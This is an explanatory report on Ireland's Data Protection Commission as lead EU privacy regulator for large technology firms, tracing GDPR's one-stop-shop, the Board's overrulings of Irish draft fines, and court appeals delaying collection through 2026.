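# Ireland as the EU's lead privacy regulator of Big Tech, and the criticism of its enforcement

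## How EU privacy law made Ireland the lead regulator of US technology firms

The Data Protection Commission (DPC) is Ireland's independent data protection regulator. Like its counterparts in France or Poland, it takes complaints, investigates and advises. EU law gives the lead in cross-border privacy cases to the regulator of the country where a company has its European base. Google, Meta, Apple, Microsoft, TikTok and X all run their European business from Ireland, so the DPC is their lead privacy regulator for the whole EU. Since 2018, critics have accused the DPC of being slow and lenient, which it denies.

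### What the law protects and who enforces it

The EU's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), has applied since 25 May 2018. Article 4 defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person, and an online identifier or location trace can be enough to make someone identifiable (EU, 2016). "Processing" covers almost anything done with such data, from collection to deletion. Most of the duties fall on the "controller", the company that decides why and how to process the data. It needs a legal basis, such as the person's consent, and must explain its processing to the people concerned and honour their rights, such as the right to see their data or have them erased. The law also applies to companies with no office in the EU if they offer goods or services to people there or monitor their behaviour there.

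The GDPR aims both to protect privacy and to let personal data move freely between member states. No member state may restrict that movement on data protection grounds. A single market in data needs common rules and a way to reach a common answer when regulators interpret those rules differently.

Each EU member state has its own regulator to police how private companies use data, with authority over that state's territory. No central EU agency does this. The GDPR's *Section 2 Competence, tasks and powers* gives all the national regulators the same powers. They can demand information, enter premises, order a company to change or stop its processing, suspend transfers of data to countries outside the EU, and impose fines.

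Article 83 sets two ceilings for those fines. The lower one, for breaches of duties such as keeping data secure, is €10 million or 2% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The upper one is €20 million or 4%, again whichever is higher, and covers breaches of the basic principles, of people's rights or of the rules on transferring data abroad, as well as defying a regulator's order. A company with a turnover of €100 billion could therefore face a fine of up to €4 billion. In setting a fine within the ceiling, the regulator weighs the gravity and length of the breach, whether the company acted intentionally, its record and its cooperation. The fine must be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive".

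### Why the companies are in Ireland

US technology firms chose Ireland mostly for reasons other than privacy law. Ireland has taxed companies' trading profits at 12.5% since 2003, although large multinationals now face a minimum effective rate of 15%. It is an English-speaking country with plenty of graduates, and companies can staff German or Italian sales desks in Dublin without visas because any EU citizen may work there. An Irish subsidiary can also sell across the whole EU market. Google made Dublin its European headquarters in 2003, fifteen years before the GDPR applied, and Apple's base in Cork is older still. Companies that arrived later, such as TikTok, could see which privacy regulator they would have if they chose Ireland. Amazon has its EU base in Luxembourg and is regulated there instead.

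The Irish state now depends heavily on the taxes these companies pay. Corporation tax brought in almost €33 billion in 2025, up 17% from 2024, according to NewsIreland.EU's *Irish corporate tax income surges 17 percent* (2026). That was about 24% of the €137 billion in total tax receipts reported in The Irish Times' *State’s total tax revenue has doubled since 2015* (2026). The share may well rise. By September 2026 the Department of Finance expected corporation tax receipts for the year to beat its €35.3 billion projection by "a wide margin", according to The Irish Times' *Ireland’s corporate tax cake gets bigger* (2026). November alone brought in a record €10.8 billion, which The Irish Times' *Corporate tax surges to €10.8bn as new top-up rate feeds through* (2026) linked to strong technology earnings as well as the new minimum rate.

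A few companies pay most of Ireland's corporation tax. According to Revenue's 2025 statistics, cited by the trade publication Finance Dublin, the ten largest payers paid 56% and foreign-owned multinationals paid 87%. In *More concentration, more risk*, written for the Irish Fiscal Advisory Council, the state's budget watchdog, Brian Cronin (2026) estimated that three groups paid 46% of all corporation tax in 2024 and that two technology companies alone paid almost €11 billion, close to 40%. Cronin based these estimates on incomplete public accounts and calls them cruder than the council would like. The council doesn't name the companies, but the Irish Examiner's *Ireland exposed as 46% of corporation tax comes from three firms* lists the three as Apple, Microsoft and the drug maker Eli Lilly.

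Critics infer a conflict of interest from such figures. Cronin lists "tighter regulation of the industry" among the developments that could cut the technology companies' profits, and Irish tax receipts with them. The state that would bear this loss also funds the regulator. The DPC's entire 2025 budget of €29.12 million came from the exchequer, according to the Data Protection Commission's *Annual Report 2025*. However, the DPC is legally independent and earns nothing from its fines, which go to the exchequer once a court has confirmed them. The tax figures establish that the Irish state has a motive to keep these companies content, but not whether that motive has ever influenced a DPC decision.

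### The one-stop-shop, step by step

Irish tax policy matters to users in Madrid or Warsaw mainly because of the GDPR's "one-stop-shop", the rule that one national regulator leads on a company's cross-border data processing. Its supporters say it benefits everyone involved. A company deals with one regulator instead of twenty-seven, and people can complain to their home regulator in their own language instead of dealing with Dublin. *How does cross-border cooperation work under the GDPR?*, published by the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), describes the lead regulator as the main contact for the company and the local regulators as the contacts for individuals. The EDPB brings together the national regulators and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which regulates the EU's own institutions. Each case ends in one decision that applies throughout the EU, so the same app feature cannot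 be legal in Austria and illegal in Belgium.

A company's lead regulator depends on its "main establishment", defined in Article 4(16) of the GDPR. This is normally the place of its central administration in the EU. If a different EU office decides why and how to process personal data, and has the power to get those decisions carried out, that office counts instead. Under Article 56, the regulator of the country where the main establishment is located becomes the "lead authority" and the company's "sole interlocutor" for cross-border processing.

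Other regulators keep a role as "concerned authorities" if the company has an office in their country, if the processing substantially affects their residents, or if they have received a complaint. For a social network with users in every member state, nearly every EU regulator qualifies. A concerned authority may itself handle a case that relates only to an office in its country or substantially affects people only there, but it must first tell the lead authority, which has three weeks to decide whether to take the case over.

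The lead authority investigates and writes a draft decision. Article 60 of the GDPR, as adopted, requires it to send the draft to the concerned authorities "without delay" and gives them four weeks to raise a "relevant and reasoned objection". Such an objection must address whether the company broke the law or whether the action proposed against it complies with the GDPR. It must also show clearly that the draft poses significant risks to people's rights or, where relevant, to the free flow of data. If nobody objects in time, the draft binds all the authorities. If the lead authority accepts an objection, it circulates a revised draft, and the others have two weeks to respond.

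When the lead authority rejects an objection, the dispute goes to the Board under Article 65. The Board has one month to decide by a two-thirds majority, or two months in complex cases. If it misses that deadline, it has two more weeks to decide by a simple majority, with the chair's vote breaking a tie. No regulator may decide the matter on its own in the meantime. The Board's binding decision covers every point raised in a valid objection, including whether there was an infringement. The lead authority must then adopt a final decision on that basis within one month of the Board's notification.

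Ireland's regulator drafts and signs the final decision, but other EU regulators can outvote it on the contents. The company must then comply in all its EU offices. If the regulators dismiss a complaint, the authority that first received it issues that decision to the complainant.

Once the lead regulator circulates a draft decision, the fixed periods for objections, the Board's vote and the final decision add up to about four and a half months, or a little more if the draft is revised. The GDPR's 2016 text sets no fixed time limit for the investigation and drafting before that, and requires only that the lead regulator act "without delay". The other regulators can correct a draft they think is too weak, but only after it has been circulated.

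Article 66 lets a concerned authority act at once when it sees an urgent need to protect people, but only on its own territory and for at most three months. If it wants lasting measures, it can ask the Board for an urgent binding decision, which the Board adopts within two weeks by simple majority. Any regulator can also ask for one when the competent authority has failed to act in an urgent situation. The regulator must normally give reasons for the urgency, but the law presumes urgency when another authority has not given the required answer to a formal request for assistance within a month.

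### Google and the French fine of 2019

A case against Google in the GDPR's first year showed how much depends on the main establishment. On 25 and 28 May 2018 two privacy groups complained about Google to the French regulator, the CNIL. They were noyb ("None of Your Business"), a Vienna group led by the lawyer Max Schrems, and La Quadrature du Net, which acted for 10,000 people. The CNIL examined what happened when someone set up a Google account on a new Android phone. *The CNIL's restricted committee imposes a financial penalty of 50 Million euros* (2019), a press release on the Board's website, lists the faults. Google had scattered essential information over several documents, so users sometimes needed five or six steps to reach it. The setting for personalised advertising was ticked in advance, and users had to agree to all of Google's purposes together. On 21 January 2019 the CNIL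 fined Google €50 million.

Google's main objection was that the case belonged in Dublin. Its Irish company had been its European headquarters for about fifteen years, employed more than 3,600 people and sold its advertising, according to the law firm Mason Hayes & Curran's *Lessons from Google’s €50m GDPR fine*. The CNIL replied that having finance and personnel departments in Ireland did not matter, because the Irish office had no decision-making power over the processing in the complaints. It also pointed to Google's privacy policy, which did not mention the Irish company as controller, and to that company's failure to appoint a data protection officer to oversee Google's processing in the EU, according to Inside Privacy's *Google fined €50 million in France for GDPR violation*.

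France's highest administrative court, the Council of State (2020), agreed with the CNIL and found that Google Ireland met neither half of the definition. The court found no sign that Google Ireland managed or controlled Google's other European subsidiaries, so it was not a central administration. It also did not take the decisions on Android, which Google's US parent alone developed and operated. Without a main establishment in the EU, Google had no lead authority, and every national regulator was free to act on its own territory. The Irish regulator had itself stated in The Irish Times in August 2018 that it was not Google's lead authority.

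On 22 January 2019, the day after the French fine, Google gave its Irish company new responsibilities for data processing in Europe, as it had announced beforehand, and the DPC became its lead authority. Schrems welcomed the French ruling, in noyb's *€50 million fine for Google confirmed by French Court*, because companies could no longer escape other regulators simply by declaring themselves Irish. Such a declaration is indeed not enough, but the test is where a company takes its decisions, which the company controls. A company that wants the Irish regulator can therefore have it by moving real authority to its Irish office.

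### How far other regulators can act alone

A Belgian case raised the question of whether a regulator elsewhere in the EU can bypass the DPC by suing a company in its own courts when the company's main establishment is in Ireland. In September 2015, before the GDPR was adopted, Belgium's privacy regulator took Facebook to court in Brussels for tracking Belgians' browsing through cookies, hidden pixels and "Like" buttons, including people with no Facebook account. The regulator won in February 2018, and Facebook appealed. The GDPR began to apply while the appeal was pending, and the Brussels appeal court asked the EU's highest court whether the Belgian regulator could still pursue the case now that Facebook had a lead authority in Ireland.

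The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-645/19 Facebook Ireland and Others* (2021) held that, as a general rule, only the lead authority can find that a company's cross-border processing breaks the GDPR. Another regulator may take the company to court only where the GDPR exceptionally lets that regulator make such a finding itself, in purely local cases (Article 56(2)) or urgent ones (Article 66), and it must also follow the cooperation procedure. If those conditions are met, the company need not have an office in that regulator's country. The Belgian regulator's action against Facebook could also continue under the older EU directive for conduct that took place while that directive was in force.

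The judges held that the lead authority may not ignore the views of the other authorities, and that a relevant and reasoned objection from one of them blocks its draft decision, at least for a time. Lorna Woods (2021), a professor of internet law at the University of Essex, wrote that the case had drawn attention because the system relies on trust between member states, their enthusiasm for enforcement varies, and some of the largest companies had settled in the same small member state.

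## 2018 to 2023: slow cases, small proposed fines and overrulings by other regulators

Critics first complained that the DPC hardly ever finished a big case. In September 2021 the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a Dublin rights group, published figures that critics still quote. By May of that year the DPC was lead authority in 164 cases of EU-wide significance and had left 98% of them unresolved, according to ITPro's *Irish data regulator fails to resolve 98% of big tech GDPR cases*. It had sent other EU regulators four draft decisions in three years, while Spain's regulator had sent 41 with a smaller budget and fewer staff. Other regulators can object only once they have a draft, so ICCL argued that the DPC's delays had paralysed EU enforcement against the largest technology companies.

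*Why Ireland is the Achilles heel of the EU’s fightback* (2025), from the campaign network European Digital Rights (EDRi), reports decisions in four out of 196 cases by 2021. This total is larger, but four is about 2% of either total.

The DPC's deputy commissioner, Graham Doyle, told ITPro that ICCL's statistics were inaccurate and that the DPC had resolved more than 600 of the roughly 1,200 cross-border complaints it had received from other regulators since May 2018. But Doyle was counting complaints, many of which end in "amicable resolution", a settlement between the person and the company with no finding on the law. The DPC could close half its complaints this way and still finish almost none of the investigations that might change how a company treats all its users. EDRi adds that the DPC often accepted a company's assurance that a problem was over and treated the complaint as withdrawn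 unless the complainant objected.

Google and Meta do not have their European bases in Spain, which weakens the comparison with that country. In July 2021 the DPC had at least 28 privacy investigations open into large technology companies, ten of them into Facebook, according to BNN Bloomberg's *WhatsApp in line for fine as data watchdogs resolve dispute*.

In May 2021 the European Parliament called on the European Commission to take legal action against Ireland for failing to enforce the GDPR properly. The Commission settled for closer monitoring, after ICCL complained to the EU Ombudsman that it was not checking how Ireland applied the law. The Ombudsman found the Commission's approach "appropriate" but recommended that it watch the DPC's big technology cases more closely. In January 2023 the Commission asked every national regulator to report progress on its large cases every two months.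 The Irish Times' *GDPR complaints system is an unfair burden on Ireland* called this a tactful way of not singling out Ireland.

### The DPC's explanation for the delays

Helen Dixon, who ran the DPC until early 2024, has blamed much of the delay on the law. The GDPR set no detailed procedures for cross-border cases, so national administrative law had to fill the gap, and the early cases brought disputes "at every single step", Dixon told a conference reported in the Law Society of Ireland's *GDPR not useful for systemic issues* (2026). A company's main establishment was disputed in "almost every big case". The GDPR also sets no priorities among complaints, so regulators handled disputes over neighbours' security cameras and golf scores in the order they arrived.

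The DPC's investigation of Facebook's data transfers to the United States supports Dixon's account. Schrems first complained about the transfers in June 2013. In July 2020, the EU's Court of Justice held in *Schrems II* that US law did not adequately protect Europeans' data from surveillance. The DPC sent Facebook a preliminary draft decision six weeks later. Facebook went to court within two weeks, and the case lasted until May 2021, when Facebook lost. Schrems brought a separate challenge, which the DPC settled. The DPC then took two rounds of submissions from Facebook, Schrems and the US government before it circulated a draft to other regulators in July 2022. These dates come from the EDPB's *Binding Decision 1/2023 on the dispute submitted by the Irish SA* (2023).

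But litigation does not explain every delay. The DPC opened its inquiry into Instagram's advertising in August 2018, finished the inquiry report in April 2021 and took another eight months to produce a preliminary draft decision. The timeline in the EDPB's *Binding Decision 4/2022 on the dispute submitted by the Irish SA* (2023) shows no court case in those years, although noyb and the company both argued with the DPC over the inquiry's scope.

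Funding was also a problem. In 2018, when the DPC became lead regulator for much of the world's technology industry, it had a budget of about €11.7 million and roughly 110 staff. The DPC reported that it had 295 staff by the end of 2025 and funding of €29.12 million for that year. Even ICCL thought the Irish state had underfunded the regulator for years, though by 2021 it was the fifth best funded in the EU. The DPC also argued that it could not rush complex cases that would set the first interpretations of a new law. The Irish Times accepted the point about funding but thought the pace was "more like a go-slow protest".

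### What the Board changed

When the drafts did arrive, other regulators often thought them too weak. Between November 2020 and August 2023 the Board settled eight Article 65 disputes over Irish drafts, and it made the outcome stricter each time. The only other Article 65 dispute it settled in that period concerned a French draft about the hotel group Accor.

| Case and date of the Board's decision | What the DPC proposed | What the Board changed | Final fine |
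|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter, handling of a data breach (November 2020) | €135,000 to €275,000 | Ordered a higher fine | €450,000 |
| WhatsApp, information given to users and non-users (July 2021) | €30 million to €50 million | Added breaches and ordered a higher fine | €225 million |
| Instagram, children's data (July 2022) | A fine, but no finding that Instagram lacked a legal basis for publishing children's contact details | Added that finding and told the DPC to reassess the fine | €405 million |
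| Facebook, advertising (December 2022) | €28 million to €36 million; contract accepted as legal basis | Rejected contract as legal basis, added unfairness, ordered higher fines | €210 million |
| Instagram, advertising (December 2022) | €18 million to €23 million; contract accepted as legal basis | Same as for Facebook | €180 million |
| WhatsApp, service improvement and security (December 2022) | No new fine; contract accepted as legal basis | Rejected contract as legal basis, ordered a fine | €5.5 million |
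| Meta, Facebook data sent to the US (April 2023) | Suspension of transfers, no fine | Ordered a fine and an end to unlawful storage in the US | €1.2 billion |
| TikTok, children's data (August 2023) | A fine for other breaches | Added a breach of the fairness principle | €345 million |

The final fines come to about €2.57 billion, well over half of the €4.04 billion that the DPC has imposed since May 2018. In the six cases where the table gives the DPC's proposed fine or shows that it proposed none, the final fines exceed the highest amounts it proposed by a total of about €1.7 billion. The DPC had therefore not planned to impose about two-fifths of the total that it cites as evidence that it is a tough regulator.

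The Twitter case was the simplest and involved the least money. Twitter had reported a data breach late and had not documented it properly. German regulators wanted a fine of up to $22 million, according to All Global News' *WhatsApp Facebook data sharing transparency under review by EU DPAs*. The DPC eventually imposed €450,000.

In the first WhatsApp case, the regulators disagreed about the law as well as the fine. WhatsApp collected non-users' phone numbers from its users' address books and converted them into shortened codes, a technique called lossy hashing. The Polish regulator pointed out that if the codes did not make people anonymous, WhatsApp had more obligations to them than the DPC had found. The Board agreed and told the DPC to widen its findings, according to Erdem & Erdem's *Newsletter-2021* (2021). Eight regulators had objected to the draft, and the final fine was more than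 four times the top of the DPC's range. WhatsApp had set aside €77.5 million for possible fines, which was also more than the DPC had proposed.

The DPC defended leniency most fully in the case on US transfers. It had found that Meta (formerly Facebook) was breaking the law by sending users' data to the United States, and it proposed ordering the company to stop. No regulator disputed those findings, and the Austrian and German regulators praised the analysis. But the DPC argued that a fine would add nothing useful to such a drastic order, and that it would be disproportionate because Meta had relied in good faith on transfer methods that the law provided for until *Schrems II* settled their status.

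Austria, France, Germany and Spain objected that a suspension would only stop future transfers and that Meta should also be fined for past ones. The EDPB found that Meta had acted with "at least the highest degree of negligence". It told the DPC to start its calculation of the fine at between 20% and 100% of the legal maximum, and also ordered Meta to stop unlawfully storing in the US the data it had already transferred. In its decision of 12 May 2023, the DPC fined Meta €1.2 billion. Two months later, before the suspension was due to take effect, the European Commission approved a new legal basis for transfers to the US. Under the DPC's original plan, Meta would therefore have received no fine for years of unlawful transfers, and the suspension would never have started.

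### The Facebook advertising case

noyb complained about Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp on 25 May 2018, the same day as its complaint about Google. The French regulator decided the Google case in less than eight months. The Facebook case, which went to Dublin, took four years and seven months.

The case concerned the legal basis for personalised advertising, meaning ads that a platform selects by analysing what its users do. Article 6 of the GDPR lists consent, which must be a free choice, as one legal basis for processing personal data. Another is that the processing is necessary to perform a contract with the person, as when a shop needs an address to deliver a parcel. Just before the GDPR began to apply, Facebook changed its terms of service and required users to accept them to keep their accounts. It then treated personalised advertising as part of the contract. noyb called this "forced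 consent" because anyone who refused had to leave Facebook.

The DPC circulated its Facebook draft on 6 October 2021, according to the Swiss legal site datenrecht.ch, and the matching Instagram draft on 1 April 2022. It sided with Meta on the main question, finding that the company did not have to ask for consent and could in principle rely on the contract. But it also found that Meta had failed to tell users clearly what it did with their data and on what legal basis. For this it proposed fines of €28 million to €36 million over Facebook and €18 million to €23 million over Instagram.

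The DPC called the Instagram breaches serious because they affected a large share of Europe's population. But it argued for restraint because it thought Meta had been negligent but had not broken the law on purpose, and that any estimate of what Meta had gained by being vague would involve "an element of speculation". The EDPB decision on Instagram contains both the DPC's reasoning and the replies to it.

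Ten regulators objected to the Instagram draft. The German authorities calculated that the top of the proposed range was about 0.03% of Meta's worldwide turnover and 0.72% of the maximum fine. The Dutch regulator said Meta took in about $235 million a day and would earn back the proposed fine in a few hours. The Norwegian regulator added that in 2020 Meta had set aside €1 billion for risks that included privacy fines. Most objectors also rejected the DPC's reading of the contract rule.

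The DPC replied to the objections on 1 July 2022 and stood by its draft. Seven regulators maintained their objections, and on 11 August the dispute went to the Board. When the Board's secretariat asked for the correspondence on the scope of the investigation, the DPC declined to send it. It thought the draft and the material already supplied were enough, and worried that the Board might rely on documents whose contents the DPC had never put to Meta as allegations.

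On 5 December the Board reversed the main finding. The EDPB's *Facebook and Instagram decisions* state that personalised advertising was not a core element of either service, so Meta could not claim that it was necessary to perform the contract. On the DPC's reading, a company could have avoided the strict rules on consent by writing its preferred use of data into its terms. The Board required the DPC to impose a "significantly higher" fine for the poor information, add a fine for the lack of a legal basis, and order Meta to comply within three months. The Board agreed that it lacked precise information about Meta's financial gain, but told the DPC to find out whether it could estimate the gain.

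The DPC adopted its final decisions on 31 December 2022. It fined Meta €210 million over Facebook and €180 million over Instagram (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *Meta fined 390 million for unlawful processing of personal data*). The total was more than six times the maximum the DPC had proposed.

In July 2023 the Court of Justice issued a judgment supporting the Board's legal position. It held, in a German case about Facebook, that a company can rely on a contract only for processing that is objectively indispensable to what the contract promises. Meta had moved to another legal basis by then, and its advertising continued. Norway imposed a temporary ban that summer, then took the matter to the Board under the GDPR's urgency procedure. In October the Board told the DPC to ban Meta from using either legal basis for personalised advertising across the EU and the rest of the European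 Economic Area.

Most of the delay came before the DPC sent other regulators a draft decision. In the Instagram case, that took more than three and a half years. The dispute took another nine months, twice the roughly four and a half months that the GDPR's fixed periods add up to. Those periods don't include the time the lead authority spends answering objections, and the Board's period starts only once the file is complete, which in this case was on 5 October, eight weeks after the referral.

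### How often other regulators overruled Ireland

In May 2023 ICCL reported that the Board had overruled three-quarters of Ireland's decisions in EU-wide investigations. That figure covers a handful of completed investigations and excludes the hundreds of complaints that the DPC had closed. The DPC fined Meta's companies, Twitter and TikTok ten times from 2020 to 2023, and eight of those cases, a similar proportion, had gone to the Board. The other two were fines on Meta of €17 million and €265 million over data security.

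The share of cases in which the DPC was overruled would be tiny if measured against all cross-border complaints, but that figure would be a poor measure of its legal judgment, because a settlement contains no finding for other regulators to challenge. The smaller denominator is therefore fairer, as long as it isn't mistaken for the DPC's whole caseload. The overrulings also differed greatly. In the advertising cases the Board rejected the DPC's central legal conclusion, whereas in the case on US transfers it accepted every finding and changed only the remedy.

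The DPC argues that the GDPR provides for disputes and that they show the system working. Dixon said in 2026 that the dispute procedure had produced "some of the strongest harmonised interpretations" of the law, although the one-stop-shop as a whole was "at best a partial success", according to the Law Society of Ireland. The DPC's argument explains the dispute over contracts reasonably well, since no EU court had settled that question when the DPC wrote its drafts. It is less convincing on fines, because if the DPC and its peers had merely differed over new law, some of the corrections might have lowered the proposed fines, and none did.

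The test for a valid objection may partly explain why no correction favoured a company. An objecting regulator must show that the draft decision puts people's rights or the free flow of data at risk, which is hard to do if its complaint is that the draft is too harsh. But the test does not explain why so many regulators thought the proposed fines were too low to deter anyone.

Wojciech Wiewiórowski, the European Data Protection Supervisor, thought the problem went beyond Ireland. In 2022 he told a conference that there was still not enough enforcement, "in particular against Big Tech", and suggested that the Board should handle the biggest cases. Kaye reported in *Regulator calls for big tech privacy cases to be handled* that the Commission was unlikely to reopen the GDPR so soon.

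### The courts on the Board's powers

The DPC accepted the higher fines in the advertising cases but asked the EU's General Court to annul another part of the Board's decisions on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp (Case T-70/23 and two joined cases). That part required the DPC to carry out a new investigation into whether Meta was using especially sensitive data, such as information about health, religion or sexual orientation, and then to issue a new draft decision. The DPC argued that the Board settles disputes about draft decisions and has no power to direct an independent national regulator to open a broad investigation.

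EDRi saw the lawsuit as defiance because the DPC had sued the Board instead of investigating Meta. The DPC had a serious point about who decides how a national regulator uses its limited staff. But if the Board could not order a wider investigation, a lead authority could keep an awkward question from its peers by leaving it out of the investigation. In January 2025, more than two years after the Board gave its order, the General Court ruled against the DPC and held that the Board may require a lead authority to widen its investigation.

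WhatsApp asked the General Court to annul the Board's 2021 decision that had led to its €225 million fine. In December 2022 the court refused to hear the case because it regarded the Board's decision as an intermediate step. It said that WhatsApp could challenge only the DPC's final decision, in the Irish courts.

WhatsApp appealed, with Germany intervening on the Board's side. The Court of Justice of the European Union set that order aside in its *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber) of 10 February 2026* (2026) (Case C-97/23 P). According to the court's press release, *GDPR* (2026), the Board's decision directly affected WhatsApp because it settled the dispute definitively and left the DPC no discretion to change the result. The court sent the case back to the General Court to rule on the merits, including whether WhatsApp had broken the law in the way the Board found. Companies can now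 challenge a Board decision directly in the EU courts, as well as the DPC's final decision in Ireland.

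## 2024 to 2026: large fines, court appeals and little money collected

Between September 2024 and September 2026, the DPC imposed five large fines on technology companies, totalling €1.585 billion. None of the cases went to the Board as a dispute. But the inquiries took more than five and a half years on average, and litigation followed in the Irish courts.

| Company and date of fine | Conduct | Fine | Length of inquiry |
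|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, September 2024 | Stored some users' passwords in readable text | €91 million | 5 years 5 months |
| LinkedIn, October 2024 | Analysed users' behaviour and targeted ads without a valid legal basis | €310 million | 6 years 2 months |
| Meta, December 2024 | Security design and reporting failures linked to the theft of Facebook access tokens | €251 million | 6 years 2 months |
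| TikTok, April 2025 | Gave staff in China access to European users' data without ensuring EU-level protection | €530 million | 3 years 7 months |
| Google, September 2026 | Used location data unlawfully, explained this poorly and kept some of the data too long | €403 million | 6 years 7 months |

### What the companies did

Both Meta cases concerned security. In early 2019 Meta told the DPC that it had stored some passwords unencrypted on its internal systems. In the other case, attackers in September 2018 exploited a Facebook feature that let users see their own profile as others saw it. They obtained access tokens, the digital keys that keep people logged in, and used them to get into about 29 million accounts, about 3 million of them in Europe. Most of the €251 million fine was for Facebook's failure to build data protection into its design.

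LinkedIn's case resembled the earlier one about Facebook advertising. The Data Protection Commission rejected all three legal bases the company gave for its targeted ads: consent, contract and "legitimate interests", which lets a company process data for its own purposes unless people's rights outweigh them.

TikTok stored its European users' data in Singapore and the United States, but staff of its parent group, ByteDance, could access it from China. The DPC found that TikTok had not verified that the data was protected to a standard essentially equivalent to the EU's, and that it had not told users about the access from China until December 2022. The DPC fined TikTok €485 million for the first breach and €45 million for the second, according to The Irish Times' *TikTok given High Court permission to challenge €530m fine* (2025). TikTok had told the DPC throughout the inquiry that it kept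 no European data on servers in China, but in April 2025 it admitted that some had been stored there. The DPC opened a second inquiry in July and inspected TikTok's offices in November.

The Google inquiry covered three features. Web & App Activity recorded what people did on Google's services, Location History kept a map of where they went, and Location Accuracy helped Android phones determine their position. The Data Protection Commission (2026) found that Google had used location data unlawfully and unfairly in the first two and had been unclear about all three. It said people could have been unaware that Google was using their location to influence them with ads. The Commission made eight findings of infringement and imposed eight fines, according to The Irish Times' *Google challenges €403m fine over processing of user location data* (2026).

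That inquiry covered Google's conduct only up to 4 February 2020, so the decision came more than six and a half years after that period ended. Some of the complaints behind it dated from 2018, and Google had already changed several of its practices, as The Irish Times' *Google fine of more than €400m a win for data protection watchdogs* (2026) noted. The DPC still gave the company six months to make its processing comply with the law.

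### Why other regulators stopped overruling Ireland

No other regulator objected to the DPC's draft decisions on LinkedIn and TikTok, or to either of its drafts on Meta. In the Google case, the DPC thanked its peers for their help and mentioned no dispute.

The DPC had changed its approach since the overrulings of 2020 to 2023. In the LinkedIn case it applied the strict view of when a contract justifies using personal data, which the Board had imposed on it in the Facebook case. The Board had also adopted common guidelines on calculating fines in May 2023. The DPC was now proposing much larger fines. LinkedIn's alone was almost three times the combined maximum of about €109 million that the DPC had proposed for Twitter, WhatsApp's first case, and Facebook and Instagram advertising.

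The lack of disputes is weaker evidence that the fines were high enough. A dispute adds months to a case and the test for a valid objection is hard to meet, so a regulator may accept a fine it thinks is too low. The €403 million fine is little more than 0.1% of the 2024 revenue of Google's parent, Alphabet, which was $350 billion. The legal maximum is 4%.

Regulators also settle some disagreements before they reach the Board. In 2025 one regulator objected to the DPC's draft decision on Microsoft, which had refused a user's request for data from a suspended OneDrive account and then deleted the data. The DPC revised the draft until all the regulators accepted it.

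The lack of disputes is also limited evidence because many inquiries are unfinished. The DPC had 53 cross-border inquiries open at the end of 2025, and its inquiry into TikTok was the only large one it finished that year.

### Why most of the money remains unpaid

By September 2026 the DPC had imposed about €4.5 billion in fines and collected barely €20 million, according to The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026). That is less than 0.5% of the total. In 2025 the DPC imposed more than €530 million and collected €125,000.

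Under Ireland's Data Protection Act 2018, nobody has to pay a DPC fine until a court confirms it. A company has 28 days to appeal. If it doesn't, the DPC asks the Circuit Court to confirm the fine, which the court does unless it sees good reason not to. If the company does appeal, the court can confirm the fine, change it or annul it.

The only fine the DPC collected in 2025 was the €125,000 from the City of Dublin Education and Training Board. The board is a public body that also runs Ireland's student grants service, so the money stayed within the Irish state. Malware on the board's web server had put the data of about 13,000 people at risk. The board accepted the DPC's findings, apologised and did not oppose confirmation of the fine, but the court approved it only in December, almost six months after the DPC's decision in June.

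The DPC did not choose this arrangement, and the GDPR does not require it. The GDPR entitles companies to an effective court remedy, but in France, for example, an appeal does not automatically suspend a CNIL fine. The Irish rule spares a company from paying a large sum that a court may later cancel. It also gives every company with a large fine a reason to appeal, because legal fees are small compared with several hundred million euros.

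TikTok's Irish arm has made legal provisions of more than €900 million, according to The Irish Times' *TikTok’s Irish arm cuts headcount by 600 as legal provisions rise* (2026). That is more than the €875 million total of its two DPC fines, so the delay doesn't necessarily mean that the companies can't pay.

### LinkedIn and the standard of review

LinkedIn appealed on 18 November 2024, but the High Court first had to decide what kind of appeal Irish law allowed. The 2018 Act deals with appeals against fines in one section and with other appeals in another. The parties disagreed about whether LinkedIn could challenge the whole decision under the section on fines, how closely the court should examine the DPC's reasoning, and whether the company could introduce evidence the DPC had not seen.

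The court heard three days of argument in December 2025, and the Attorney General took part because the case raised questions of constitutional and EU law. On 20 April 2026, the High Court judge Cahill (2026) ruled in *LinkedIn Ireland Unlimited Company -v- Data Protection Commission* and set a standard of review with no presumption that the DPC is right. Irish courts have often deferred to specialist regulators and overturned them only for a serious and significant error. Without that deference, the DPC has to persuade a judge that its findings and figures are right. This partly supports its argument that it cannot hurry big cases, but does not explain why a case would take six years.

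Settling these ground rules took seventeen months, and the court had still not heard LinkedIn's appeal itself. Two Meta appeals that raised the same questions were also waiting, and in October 2025 the High Court refused to hold a separate trial of those questions.

In May 2025 the Court of Appeal reversed a High Court decision that had let Meta put another appeal on hold while the EU courts dealt with WhatsApp's challenge to the Board. It held that judges should grant such pauses sparingly and only to avoid injustice.

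### TikTok's fine and its transfers to China

The DPC gave TikTok six months to make its data transfers to China lawful or suspend them. TikTok appealed on eleven grounds, from unfair procedure to errors in setting the fine, according to the law firm Arthur Cox's *The TikTok decision*. It also challenged the constitutionality of the DPC's power to impose what TikTok called a "penal" fine.

TikTok asked the High Court to suspend the orders to change its conduct until the appeal was over. It argued that complying would mean moving thousands of staff and spending billions of dollars, and that it could not undo those steps if it won. The DPC replied that users' fundamental rights would be at risk for as long as the transfers continued.

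In November 2025 the High Court judge Mulcahy (2025) sided with TikTok on this point in *TikTok Technology Limited v Data Protection Commission*. A freeze carried the least risk of injustice, according to Irish Legal News' *High Court*, but on condition that TikTok tell its users about the DPC's decision in plain language and do what it could to get its appeal heard by March 2026. The DPC appealed to the Supreme Court, which dismissed the appeal on 30 April 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Supreme Court dismissed Data Protection Commission appeal*.

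The court ruled on the main appeal on 3 June, in *Tiktok Technology Limited and Anor -v- Data Protection Commission* (Mulcahy, 2026). It rejected most of TikTok's grounds and upheld both findings of infringement. But it sent the orders back to the DPC to reconsider, so TikTok could continue the transfers in the meantime, according to The Next Web's *Irish court tells regulator to reconsider TikTok’s China data-transfer ban* (2026).

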